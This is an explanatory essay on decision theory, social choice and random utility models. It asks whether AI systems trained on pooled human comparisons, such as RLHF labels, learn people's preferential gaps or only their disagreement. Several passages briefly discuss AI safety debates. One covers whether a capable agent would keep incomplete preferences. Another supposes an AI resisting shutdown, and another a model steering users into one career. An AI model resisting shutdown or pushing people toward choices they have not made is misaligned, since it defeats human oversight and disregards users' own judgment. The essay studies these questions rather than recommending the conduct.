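# Does a model trained on many people's choices learn their inability to compare options, or only their disagreement?

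## Two reasons why answers to the same question split

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots partly on people's choices. In a common procedure, a worker reads two draft replies to the same request and marks the better one. The developers collect many workers' marks and adjust the system until it produces the kind of reply that tends to win. The marks split on some pairs. Workers may disagree about which reply is better, or they may be unable to say which is better and pick one only because the form requires it. Any collection of human choices has the same ambiguity. This matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, because a system trained on the choices might learn people's inability to compare options, or only their disagreement.

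### Indifference and the preferential gap

Economists and decision theorists describe what a person wants with a *preference relation*, which holds between options A and B when she regards A as at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A if she regards A as at least as good as B but not B as at least as good as A, and she strictly prefers B in the reverse case. If she regards each option as at least as good as the other, she is *indifferent*. If she regards neither as at least as good as the other, she has a *preferential gap*, also called incomparability, which means that she prefers neither option and does not value them equally. A preference relation is *complete* if it has no gaps.

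Most of utility theory assumes completeness, meaning that a person can always rank two alternatives or call them equally desirable. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theorem on expected utility depends on this assumption, conceded that a person who sometimes can do neither may be the more realistic case. Karni and Vierø open a working paper on incomplete preferences with the passage. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) attributes gaps in people's preferences to values that share no common scale. Its example is someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to one with material security and no political freedom. The paper holds that such gaps actually occur and cites laboratory work in support.

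A gap looks a lot like indifference from the outside, because in both cases the person leans towards neither option. The standard way to tell them apart is the *sweetening test*. The Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) recounts the best-known example, which comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone has no preference between becoming a lawyer (A) and becoming a philosopher (B). The lawyer's salary then rises slightly, which turns A into a better option, A+. If she was indifferent, the two careers were exactly level, so she should now prefer A+ to B. If she had a gap, she may well still have no preference, because a little more money does not help her weigh a legal career against a philosophical one.

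In symbols, with ≻ for strict preference and ~ for indifference, the reasoning is short:

1. She prefers the improved career to the original: A+ ≻ A.
2. If she were indifferent between the originals, A ~ B, then A+ ≻ B would follow.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
4. So she is not indifferent between A and B, and since she strictly prefers neither, she has a gap.

A small improvement that fails to settle the choice is enough to establish a gap. One that does settle it proves little, because a gap only has to survive *some* improvements. Many people with a real gap would go to law school if the lawyer's salary doubled. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) contrasts two other pairs. Adding or removing any bill decides the choice between two pots of ten dollar bills. But adding a dollar to a Fabergé egg might not change anything for someone choosing between the egg and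 a long-lost wedding album.

Step 2 also assumes a form of transitivity, that anything better than one of two equally good options is better than the other. Someone who fails to notice the rise, or whose judgments are not transitive in this way, could fail the test without having a gap. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact rationality conditions under which arguments of this type reveal incompleteness, so a failed sweetening is good evidence of a gap only in a person who meets them. Philosophers also disagree about whether hard cases involve true incomparability or some fourth relation such as "parity", a kind of rough equality. Both views fit the definition of a gap used here, because on either one the person neither ranks the options nor finds them exactly equal.

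### Two populations, one set of answers

People who cannot compare their options still have to act. The graduate ends up in some career, and a worker who cannot rank two replies still ticks a box. Thornley warns that an agent that must choose may do so arbitrarily, which does not show that it was indifferent. This problem is worst under *forced choice*, where a question allows only "A" or "B", with no tie, abstention or "cannot compare". Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) say in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that developers usually collect comparisons for language models this way. They prove that a person who must choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the learning system, because she may randomise and reverse her earlier answer when shown the same pair again.

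A reversal of that kind is visible only if someone records who gave each answer. A *demonstrator* is a person whose choices, text or ratings enter the training data. The data are *pooled* when they combine many demonstrators' choices without a record of who made which. In pooled data, an "A" followed by a "B" could come from one person who changed her answer, or from two people in *disagreement*, meaning that they hold opposite strict preferences over the same pair.

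Suppose a researcher draws a thousand people from each of two large populations and asks each person, once, to choose between law and philosophy.

In the divided population, half the people firmly prefer law and half firmly prefer philosophy, and a small pay rise would not change anyone's mind. In the undecided population, nobody can rank the two careers, and each person picks at random when made to answer. A sample of 1,000 answers from either population splits about 500 to 500. The split also varies by the same amount from sample to sample, because each answer has an even chance of being "law" in both cases.

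The sweetening test does not help with pooled answers, even though it was designed to detect gaps. The table shows the share of each population that picks each option, including a third population of indifferent people for comparison.

| Population | A against B | A+ against B | A+ against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided: half firmly prefer A, half firmly prefer B | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 |
| Undecided: nobody can rank A and B, each flips a coin | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 |
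| Indifferent: everybody values A and B equally, each flips a coin | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

The test still picks out the indifferent population, which is what philosophers use it for, but it cannot separate the undecided population from the divided one. The totals stay the same in both, because the pay rise leaves each person in the undecided population stuck and is too small to outweigh anyone's firm preference in the divided one. In general, pooled forced choices provably cannot separate these two populations. Telling them apart requires something more, such as repeated questions to the same person or a "cannot compare" button.

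The coin toss is a convenient assumption, though perhaps not the most realistic one, about the *completion rule*, which is how a person with a gap answers a forced choice. Messerli and Reuter, who discuss a similar choice between law and art, call a coin toss a reasonable strategy when two options are equally good, but philosophers still debate whether it is also reasonable in a hard case. People might instead follow habit and take the more familiar option, or the one listed first. If nine in ten of the undecided population chose law this way, the pooled answers would resemble a near-consensus, although nobody in the population ranks law above philosophy.

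### What a model can get wrong

We can ask a model the same questions, even though it has no career to choose. It acts as if it had a gap between A and B when it doesn't reliably favour either, still doesn't after a small improvement to one of them, but reliably chooses A+ (a slightly improved A) over A.

A model trained to reproduce the divided population's answers in their observed proportions will pick law over philosophy half the time, pick better-paid law over philosophy half the time, and always pick better-paid law over plain law. By the definition just given, it acts as if it had a gap, although none of its demonstrators has one and they only disagree with each other. This is the first possible error, and it leads the model to treat a user who firmly prefers philosophy as though she found the choice hard.

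The model can also make the opposite error and *act as if there were one ranking where people's preferences have gaps*. Suppose habit tips the undecided population towards law, 53 to 47, and training rewards the model for giving the more common answer. The model will then recommend law every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about this outcome. In one of their examples, a system built to regard a certain career as best might steer people into it, when it should have respected that they had formed no preference.

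No training procedure can avoid both errors using these data alone. The divided population and the undecided one, which chooses by coin flip, supply the same data, so the same procedure produces the same model for both. That model's treatment of A and B can accurately reflect at most one of the two populations. To do better, a developer would need information from another source.

Real systems also pool many people's choices. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the procedure described in the opening paragraph, developers fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score, to people's comparisons, and then train the system to earn high scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that although its inventors designed it for a single person, developers almost always apply it to comparisons from several labellers. The earlier stage of training, in which a language model learns to imitate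 human text, also draws on many people's writing. Scoring adds another difficulty. Any two numbers are either equal or ordered, so a reward model that gives each reply one number cannot represent a gap, even one that every labeller shares.

It is less clear how often labellers are unable to compare two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other in narrow matters such as groceries, travel plans or mathematics homework. They also point out that labellers mostly judge whether a reply is good of its kind (helpful or harmless, for example) and do not report what they want overall. If they are right, the undecided population is a poor model of workers who compare two summaries of a news story. It is a better model of people answering questions about careers, emigration or politics, on which people also disagree a good deal.

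### Where the question came from

The question of inherited gaps grew out of an argument about whether a very capable AI system must behave like an expected utility maximiser, an agent that gives every outcome a score and picks the action with the highest average score. For years many writers on AI safety held that it must. They appealed to "coherence theorems", which were said to show that any other agent will sometimes follow a plan that leaves it worse off by its own standards and better off in no respect. Thornley replied that no such theorems exist. For example, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about bad plans. It establishes that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness, so an agent with even one gap doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

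The remaining argument is known as a money pump, which Thornley credits to Chang. Take an agent with a gap between A and B and another between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It starts with A and accepts a swap for B, since it does not prefer A. Then it swaps B for A−, since it does not prefer B. It now holds A− when it could have kept A. Thornley answers that the agent's preferences don't require it to accept both swaps. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it can foresee the offers and its preferences are otherwise in order, this policy protects it from every pump of this kind and never makes it act against a preference.

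So gaps need not be a defect. Whether a trained system would have any is a separate question, which readers discussed in comments on the essay. One commenter found it hard to imagine that an advanced system able to reflect on itself would leave important choices unranked. The commenter argued that such a system, choosing between the egg and the album, would put some effort into finding out which it valued more, and that by default its choice would depend on learned heuristics and reflection, not on a built-in random process. According to the commenter, a system with a gap would have to choose between A and B at even odds, and between A+ and B at even odds, but always choose A+ over A, which seemed "unlikely and unnatural".

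The reply was that humans are generally intelligent and seem to have gaps in their preferences, so a generally intelligent agent with such gaps is at least possible. This is hard to fault, but it doesn't show what training tends to produce. Another critic asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. One suggestion was a system that learns to mimic human values and copies the gaps in them too.

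Some researchers would welcome that result, because a system with the right gaps in its preferences might leave open the choices that people haven't settled. If it had no preference about when it is shut down, it would also have no reason to resist shutdown.

But the suggestion claims more than the point about possibility. It needs the gaps to leave a mark on the training data that disagreement would not also leave, and pooled forced choices contain no such mark. The critic's heuristics raise a separate problem, because the data also include people's habits for getting through a forced choice, and a model can learn the habit without the gap behind it. A trained model that showed the behaviour the first commenter found so unnatural would not settle the dispute either, because a divided population in which everyone knows what they want would also produce even odds, even odds and certainty.

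## Social choice theory: a divided group can have the same ranking as one undecided person

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. The most cautious method is to record only what everyone agrees on. A group's *unanimity relation*, which economists also call the Pareto relation, ranks A above B only if every member does. If members disagree about a pair, it is left unranked. A group's ranking can therefore have gaps even when each member can rank every option, and an undecided person's ranking can have the same gaps.

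### Two decided people

Suppose two graduates, Nina and Paul, each rank law (A), slightly better-paid law (A+) and philosophy (B). Nina wants to be a lawyer, so she ranks A+ ≻ A ≻ B. Paul wants to be a philosopher, so he ranks B ≻ A+ ≻ A.

| Pair | Nina prefers | Paul prefers | Unanimity relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | A+ | A+ | A+ above A |
| A and B | A | B | open |
| A+ and B | A+ | B | open |

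The last column has the pattern that the sweetening test is used to detect. A third graduate who always prefers the higher salary but cannot compare law with philosophy would have exactly the same ranking.

The unanimity relation is also a *strict partial order*, which means that it is transitive and no option ranks above itself. If every member ranks A above B and B above C, then every member ranks A above C, because each member's ranking is transitive, and so the group ranks A above C too. We'd expect a sensible person who leaves some pairs of options unranked to have a strict partial order as well.

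Some theorists use "incomparable" both for options that a person can't compare and for options that divide a group. In *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009) suggest that if half of a group prefers one option and half prefers the other, it may be best to call the options incomparable. This is a reasonable way to avoid overruling anyone, but the word can then describe a pair that every member compares easily.

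### Every ranking with gaps splits into complete ones

The likeness holds in the other direction as well. Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller proved in 1941 that every partial order is the intersection of complete orders. In other words, for any ranking with gaps there is a possible group of fully decided people who have it as their unanimity relation. For a finite list of options the argument is short:

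1. Take a pair that the undecided person leaves open, say A and B. Add A ≻ B to her ranking, along with everything that follows from it by transitivity. This cannot create a cycle, because a cycle would need a chain of her existing preferences leading from B down to A, and then she would already rank B above A.
2. Do the same for the pairs that are still open until none remain. The result is a complete ranking that keeps all her original preferences and puts A above B.
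3. Start again from her original ranking and add B ≻ A. This gives a second complete ranking, which also keeps all her preferences but puts B above A.
4. Repeat this for every open pair and collect the rankings. They all agree wherever she had a preference, and at least two of them disagree wherever she had none.

The *dimension* of a partial order is the smallest number of complete rankings whose unanimous agreements reproduce it. It is two for the undecided graduate, since Nina's ranking and Paul's are enough. It is also two for someone who cannot rank anything, because any complete ranking and its reverse disagree on every pair. Two people with opposite tastes and a million people with every possible taste can have the same empty unanimity relation, so the dimension doesn't indicate how many people are in the group.

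Economists usually state the result using a set of utility functions instead of a single score. In this *multi-utility representation*, A is at least as good as B if and only if *u*(A) ≥ *u*(B) for every function *u* in the set. For the undecided graduate, one function could give A+, A and B the values 3, 2 and 1, and another could give them 2, 1 and 3.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the version for lotteries in 2004. They kept the axioms of expected utility theory except completeness, with a suitable form of continuity. They showed that there is then a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Özgür Evren and Ok studied options in general, without lotteries. If the functions don't have to be continuous, such a set always exists. One example contains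 a function for each option *x* that gives 1 to every option at least as good as *x* and 0 to the rest.

Those functions are a way of writing down one person's preferences, and none of them needs to be anyone's opinion. So the form of a ranking does not show whether it comes from one person or several.

### An undecided person, or several agents in one

Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. He doubted that the axiom describes people accurately and found it hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. The simplest interpretation of such a theory is that one person cannot rank some of her options. But the mathematics also fits a decision-maker made up of several agents, each with complete preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok give both interpretations as reasons to study incomplete preferences, and their example of the second is a coalition in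 a bargaining game.

If a couple share a shopping account, the shop's records show one customer, and what looks like that customer's indecision may be the couple's disagreement. Recording who gave each answer therefore helps to tell the two apart only if each name in the record belongs to one person.

Kenneth May went a step further in 1954 and treated a single person as an aggregate of criteria. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The three partners, *x*, *y* and *z*, differed in intelligence, looks and wealth:

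| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Looks | *y* | *z* | *x* |
| Wealth | *z* | *x* | *y* |

Each criterion gives a complete ranking, but no partner beats another on all three, so the unanimity relation of the criteria is empty. Seventeen students made circular choices, taking *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. May proposed that they picked whichever partner won on two of the three criteria. If so, the completion rule is a majority vote among the criteria.

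Such a student would give the same answer each time someone repeated the question, so she wouldn't look undecided on any one pair. She might be unable to compare some of the options and have a fixed habit for choosing between them anyway, or she might have firm preferences that go round in a circle. We can't tell which from her three answers alone.

### Where the likeness ends

A large divided group leaves more pairs of options unranked than any ordinary undecided person does. Suppose N people each rank all the options at random, independently of one another. For any two options A and B, each person is equally likely to put A above B or B above A. All N put A above B with probability (1/2)^N, and all N put B above A with the same probability, so they agree on the pair with probability 2 × (1/2)^N, or 2^(1−N).

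Two such people agree on half of all pairs, five people on one pair in 16, and ten people on one pair in 512. A list of 100 options contains 4,950 pairs, so ten people would agree on about ten of them and twenty people would most likely agree on none, even though each person can rank every pair. It is logically possible for a single person to have a ranking this incomplete, but she would struggle to make everyday choices.

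Real people's rankings are much more alike than this, but a single dissenter is still enough to break unanimity. If each member independently has a 99% chance of preferring A to B, a group of 100 is unanimous about 37% of the time, and a group of 1,000 about once in 23,000 times. The comparisons on which everyone in a large group agrees are mostly those where one option is better in some respect and worse in none, such as the same job with higher pay.

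When people are forced to choose, researchers cannot use this to recognise a divided group, because N undecided people who each flip a coin also have a probability of 2^(1−N) of all giving the same answer.

Majority rule, by contrast, leaves a pair open only when the vote is tied, which cannot happen if an odd number of people vote and all of them have strict preferences. Even among 1,000 people with random rankings, only about 2.5% of pairs would tie. But the result may not be a ranking. If May's three rankings belong to three voters instead of three criteria, one majority prefers *x* to *y*, another prefers *y* to *z*, and a third prefers *z* to *x*. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*. When voters rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is about 5.6% with three voters and approaches 9% for very large groups.

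In a Condorcet cycle, the group has a definite preference between every two options, so there is no gap, even though the lack of a best option can look like indecision. An agent with those preferences would pay a little to swap *y* for *x*, then *x* for *z*, then *z* for *y*, and end up with what it had at the start and less money. An agent with gaps can avoid such money pumps, as Thornley argued. A model trained to imitate the majority on each pair would also show no indecision, since it would pick *x* over *y* every time.

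Cycles are avoidable if people's rankings are similar enough. Pini and colleagues restate a condition from the economist Amartya Sen: among any three options, there must be one that nobody ranks first, nobody ranks second, or nobody ranks third. May's example violates this condition because each partner is ranked first once, second once and third once.

The same group of people, each able to compare every option, can have a combined ranking that leaves almost all pairs of options unranked, or hardly any, depending on the method used to combine their answers. Training procedures also differ in how they combine answers, so a model's apparent inability to compare options may be due as much to the procedure as to the people.

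### When the members have gaps of their own

So far every member could rank all the options, but Pini and colleagues let both the members and the group leave pairs of options unranked. They start from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which applies to two or more people with complete rankings of three or more options. Arrow considered rules that turn any such set of rankings into one complete group ranking. He proved that if a rule respects unanimous preferences and orders each pair only by how the members order that pair, then one member is a dictator, meaning that this member's strict preferences always become the group's.

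Allowing gaps in the group's ranking weakens Arrow's result but doesn't remove it. The unanimity relation leaves contested pairs open, and Pini and colleagues confirm that it meets both of Arrow's conditions without a dictator, even when members' own rankings have gaps. But it gives every member a veto, because the group never ranks B above A if any member ranks A above B. Pini and colleagues call a member with this veto a *weak dictator*. They prove that any rule that meets both conditions has at least one, provided that the group's ranking never has gaps among both its top options and its bottom options.

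A single member can leave a pair of options unranked in the unanimity relation, either by disagreeing with the rest or by being unable to compare the two.

Majority rule needs a way to count people who cannot compare two options. In the version that Pini and colleagues study, the group ranks A above B only if the members who prefer A outnumber everyone else, including those who cannot compare the two. Suppose that out of 100 people, 45 prefer A, 15 prefer B and 40 cannot compare them. The group leaves the pair unranked, since 45 is less than 55. If everyone is instead forced to choose and the 40 flip coins, A gets about 65 votes and B about 35, so the group ranks A above B even though 40 members still cannot compare them.

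This version of majority rule can also fail in a new way: it can rank A above B and B above C but leave A and C unranked. Pini and colleagues prove that the rule avoids such failures if Sen's condition holds for every way of filling the gaps in members' rankings. They expect this result to be useful mainly when members have few gaps and similar rankings, which excludes many of the questions where one would most want to use it.

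A pair of options in a data set may also be unranked because nobody has been asked about it yet. In *Preference aggregation and elicitation*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues distinguish incompleteness from incomparability. They call a ranking incomplete when, for example, the questioning is still under way, and call options incomparable when a person does not rank them even when asked. Further questions can supply a missing answer, but they may not help someone who cannot compare the options.

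Adding up people's utilities is another way to rank options they disagree about. John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all follow expected utility theory, a social ranking that respects unanimous preferences must order options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, considers individuals who leave some alternatives unranked. Such a person has a set of utility functions rather than a single one, so the total might favour A under one of her functions and B under another. To get a complete ranking, someone has to choose between these functions on her behalf.

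### Whether a committee would keep its gaps

Writers on AI safety have used the same comparison to argue about whether capable agents would keep any gaps in their preferences. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a committee that changes its pizza only if all members consent. One member wants pepperoni, another wants mushrooms, and the committee keeps whichever it already has. Using the dimension of a partial order, he argues that any agent whose preferences contain no cycles behaves like some such committee, and so can have gaps without being worse off for them. Wentworth and David Lorell retracted the claim that gaps do no harm in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), crediting Nate Soares with the objection. Suppose both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the first likes anchovy least of the three and the second likes it most. The first vetoes a swap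 from mushroom to anchovy, and the second vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The members can agree in advance to give up each veto with some probability, chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer, and the agreement fills in some of the committee's gaps. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this sort has an incentive to complete its preferences, though their argument assumes, among other things, that the members expect the same offers.

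In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the argument considers only agents that veto trades one at a time without looking ahead. Sami Petersen developed an alternative in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His agent compares whole plans and, when several are acceptable, rules out any that another of them strictly beat at an earlier stage. He proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow this rule without choosing a plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it knows is available. Unforeseen options may force it to treat some gaps as settled, but Petersen proves, under certain assumptions, that there will always be some options between which its choice is arbitrary. Wentworth replied that once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete, and that its behavior is what matters for shutting an AI system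 down. Petersen answered that picking one permissible plan does not show a preference for it, since the agent might pick differently next time. He added that a group of agents differs from a single agent with incomplete preferences. This seems right about the contract, because a contract needs parties who each know what they want, and an undecided person may contain no such parties. Wentworth expects that a single agent would still commit itself to the same trades, but says he has never worked through the mathematics.

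## Random utility theory: what pooled choice frequencies show

An undecided person and a divided group can have the same ranking, but developers collect choices rather than rankings. Pooling those choices leaves only frequencies, such as the share of answers that favour law over philosophy. Random utility theory, which economists and psychologists have developed since the 1950s, covers what we can infer from such frequencies about the preferences behind them.

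### One model with two interpretations

A *random utility model* explains choice frequencies with a probability distribution over complete rankings of the options. For each choice, one ranking is drawn at random, and the available option it ranks highest is chosen. If the rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 70%, the model predicts that A is chosen over B 70% of the time. H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak introduced these models in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959). They showed that in many cases drawing a whole ranking at random is equivalent to giving each option a randomly varying utility, which gives the models their name.

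Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives two interpretations of the distribution. Under the population interpretation, each person has one fixed ranking, and the probabilities are the shares of people who hold each ranking. Under the individual interpretation, a single person's ranking changes with something the observer can't see, such as her mood.

The same choice frequencies can seem bizarre when they come from one person and ordinary when they come from a group. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) imagine a politician who acts on each issue as either an unwavering republican or a committed socialist, with equal probability. This behaviour fits a random utility model perfectly, but they think most people would call it irrational. A parliament split equally between republicans and socialists would produce the same frequencies,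 and nobody would find that strange.

### An undecided person fits the model

The undecided graduate always chooses better-paid law (A+) over law (A), but flips a coin when choosing between philosophy (B) and either law option. A population in which half the people share Nina's ranking (A+ ≻ A ≻ B) and half share Paul's (B ≻ A+ ≻ A) also chooses A+ over A with frequency 1, and chooses A over B and A+ over B with frequency 1/2 each.

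Offering all three options at once doesn't distinguish the undecided graduate from the divided population. The graduate never takes A, because A+ is also available, and she flips a coin between A+ and B. In the population, half the people take A+ and half take B.

The same is true with more than three options. As the order theory showed, any ranking with gaps can be represented by a set of complete rankings that all preserve the preferences the undecided person does have. Suppose she makes each forced choice by picking one of these complete rankings at random and following it. If the share of a population holding each ranking equals her probability of picking it, the population will produce the same choice frequencies as she does for every set of options. So for every pattern of gaps, there is a completion rule that makes the pooled data identical to those of a population with no gaps.

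The three numbers also appear in Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, who use them to identify an undecided person. By the reasoning of the sweetening test, someone who randomises only between equally good options could not produce them, so they conclude that it is much more reasonable to presume that the person is indecisive. (A Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option one score and bases the choice probabilities on the score differences, cannot fit these numbers exactly either, because the even splits against B would give A and A+ the same score.)

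The argument works when we know that the choices come from one person. Ok and Tserenjigmid assume this because their theory is about individuals. We can't make that assumption about pooled data, and the population above explains the numbers just as well.

Ok and Tserenjigmid's test is also fragile in practice, because it considers whether a person ever chooses an option but not how often. If she sometimes clicks on the wrong answer, so that she occasionally chooses every option in every comparison, the test classes her choices as compatible with indifference between everything. They acknowledge this with an example in which a person picks one option over another 99% of the time. The test classes this as compatible with indifference too, although a firm preference with a few mistakes seems more likely. They recommend treating the test as a necessary but not sufficient condition.

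### What a small improvement measures

We can calculate exactly how sweetening changes the pooled frequencies when nobody has a gap. Suppose everyone prefers A+ to A and has a complete ranking without ties. Only three rankings are then possible, and *a*, *m* and *b* are the shares of people who hold each.

| Ranking | Share of people | Choice between A and B | Choice between A+ and B |
|---|---|---|---|
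| A+ ≻ A ≻ B | *a* | A | A+ |
| A+ ≻ B ≻ A | *m* | B | A+ |
| B ≻ A+ ≻ A | *b* | B | B |

The share who choose A over B is *a*, and the share who choose A+ over B is *a* + *m*. Writing P(x, y) for the share of people who choose x over y, we get

P(A+, B) − P(A, B) = *m*.

When A is sweetened to A+, its share of choices over B rises by the share of people who rank B between A and A+. If a pay rise takes law from 50% of the answers to 53%, then 3% of the population preferred philosophy to law, but by less than the pay rise was worth to them. A person who is indifferent between A and B and flips a coin counts as half a person in this calculation, so if everyone is indifferent, law goes from 50% to 100%.

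If the frequency doesn't move at all when an option is improved, that is weak evidence that people have gaps in their rankings. They may instead have firm rankings, with few people close to indifferent, which is common when the improvement is small and opinions are strong. For example, an extra fifty euros a month would hardly change how a country splits on whether to emigrate, and we would learn very little from this about whether its citizens find the question hard.

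If the share of people choosing law changes with the salary, that is only weak evidence against the presence of undecided people. Undecided people who pick law half the time at the old salary might pick it 53% of the time at the new one, perhaps because the higher number draws their attention. The formula would then estimate that 3% of the population is marginal, even though no one is.

Raising the salary in many steps does not show whether pooled choices reflect indecision or disagreement. A graduate might prefer philosophy if the raise is below €5,000, prefer law if it is above €25,000, and flip a coin in between because she cannot rank the two. Her chance of choosing law is 0, then 1/2, then 1. Two decided graduates, one who switches to law at €5,000 and one who switches at €25,000, together give the same frequencies at every salary. If we replace every undecided person in a population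 with two such decided people, the response curve stays the same. An economist would normally interpret a smooth curve as the spread of people's valuations, but it could also come from people who each cannot rank the options over a wide range of salaries.

### Which frequencies complete rankings can produce

Some frequencies do rule out a population in which everyone follows a complete ranking. For any three options x, y and z, such a population must satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

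P(x, z) ≤ P(x, y) + P(y, z).

This holds because anyone who ranks x above z must also rank x above y or y above z. Otherwise she would rank z above y and y above x, and so z above x. Everyone who counts towards the left side therefore counts at least once towards the right.

In the graduates' case, with x = A+, y = B and z = A, the inequality is 1 ≤ 1/2 + 1/2, which holds with equality. When everyone prefers A+ to A, the difference between the two sides is *m*, the share of marginal people, so equality means there are no marginal people. The frequencies are at the limit of what complete rankings can produce, but a population of decided people can still produce them.

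Under a slightly different completion rule, undecided graduates might distrust high salaries, and so pick law over philosophy 55% of the time at the ordinary salary but 45% at the higher one. Then P(A+, B) + P(B, A) would be 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. This is less than 1, so no population in which everyone follows a complete ranking could give these answers.

Even then, gaps would be only one possible cause. The seventeen students with circular choices in May's marriage experiment chose *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. As a group they violate the inequality, since P(*x*, *y*) is 1 while P(*x*, *z*) + P(*z*, *y*) is 0, but they may have had circular preferences and no gaps.

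Three voters with May's three rankings, by contrast, satisfy the inequality. Each majority in their Condorcet cycle is two to one, and 2/3 ≤ 1/3 + 1/3. Choice frequencies can therefore form a cycle and still come from complete rankings. Ok and Tserenjigmid found this when they reanalysed two experiments with 26 subjects in total. For four of the subjects, the options they chose more than half the time formed a cycle, but a random utility model still fitted their choices.

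With three options, the triangle inequalities are a complete test for pairwise choice frequencies. The test gets much harder with many options. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) reports doubts that anyone will find a manageable list of conditions that works for every number of options, because a closely related computing problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general.

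If the data also include choices from larger sets, there is a complete test, which uses sums and differences of choice frequencies called Block–Marschak polynomials. One of them here is the share who choose B from {A, B} minus the share who choose B from {A, A+, B}. If everyone has a complete ranking, this is the share who would choose B only if A+ were missing. That share is again *m*, so it cannot be negative. The other polynomials are also shares of people with particular rankings. As *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) recounts, Block and Marschak proved that none of the polynomials can be negative if a random utility model fits the data, and Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that if none is negative, such a model fits. For the coin-flipping graduate, every polynomial is either 0 or 1/2, so her choice frequencies could have come from a population of people with complete rankings.

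### Several populations can fit the same frequencies

Even an analyst who knew that everyone had a complete ranking might not be able to tell which rankings people held. Lin credits Peter Fishburn with a classic demonstration of this in 1998.

One reason is that four or more options have too many rankings for choice frequencies to determine their shares. Three options have six possible rankings, and because the shares add up to 1, five numbers determine all six. Choices from every pair and from all three options supply five independent numbers. Four options have 24 rankings and need 23 numbers, but choices from every possible set supply only 17. Five options need 119 numbers, and choices supply only 49.

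An example with four options is a legal and a philosophical career, each at an ordinary salary and at double that salary. Suppose that everyone prefers either career at double pay to either one at ordinary pay. Three populations could then give the same answers:

| Population | Both careers at double pay | Both careers at ordinary pay |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Half prefer law, half prefer philosophy | The same people prefer law, the same people prefer philosophy |
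| Switching | Half prefer law, half prefer philosophy | Each person prefers the other career |
| Undecided | Everyone flips a coin | Everyone flips a coin again |

In all three populations, choices between the two well-paid careers split evenly, and so do choices between the two ordinary ones. Any larger set contains at least one well-paid career, which wins in the same proportions in each population. The frequencies therefore match for every set of options.

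Recording each person's answers to both questions would distinguish the steady population from the switching one, because a steady person's answers always match and a switching person's never do. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) makes the general point that data on how choices from different sets are related can improve identification. The record would still not identify the undecided population, whose answers match half the time, because a decided population split equally between steady and switching people would give the same result.

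Economists can also get a unique answer by restricting the preferences people might have. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if the options are lotteries and everyone follows expected utility theory, choice frequencies determine the distribution of preferences uniquely. For example, let the prizes be €0, €50 and €100, with utilities 0, *u* and 1, where *u* differs between people. A person prefers a gamble with a chance *q* of winning €100, and otherwise nothing, to a certain €50 if *q* is greater than her *u*. The share of people who take the gamble is therefore the share with *u* below *q*, so raising *q* from 0 to 1 traces out the whole distribution of *u*.

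Lin proves that uniqueness still holds if people may also be averse to disappointment, as modeled by a theory that adds one parameter to expected utility. Under weighted expected utility, a different extension, uniqueness holds with three prizes but fails with four or more.

These results all concern distributions over complete preferences. Someone who prefers the certain €50 when *q* is below 0.4, prefers the gamble when it is above 0.6, and flips a coin in between produces the same choice frequencies as two decided people with *u* at 0.4 and 0.6. An analyst can therefore recover a unique distribution of utilities from the data and still not know whether each utility belongs to a different person.

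### A theorem on hidden types

A more hopeful result comes from Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, who show that under some conditions pooled choices from a single set of options do reveal how many people have incomplete preferences. They divide the population into *types*. All members of a type choose each option with the same probability, and an analyst sees only the total share that each option receives. In symbols,

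*p* = *M*π,

where *p* lists the options' shares, π lists the unknown shares of the types, and *M* is a table with one column per type that gives the probability with which that type picks each option. The analyst need not know these probabilities to check whether the theorem applies. She only has to know which options each type might pick and which it never picks.

The condition is that a *matching* exists, meaning that each type can be assigned a different option that it sometimes picks. If there is at least one matching, the types' shares are identifiable for almost all values of the probabilities in *M*. If there is exactly one, they are identifiable for all values. If there is none, they are never identifiable, however much data the analyst collects.

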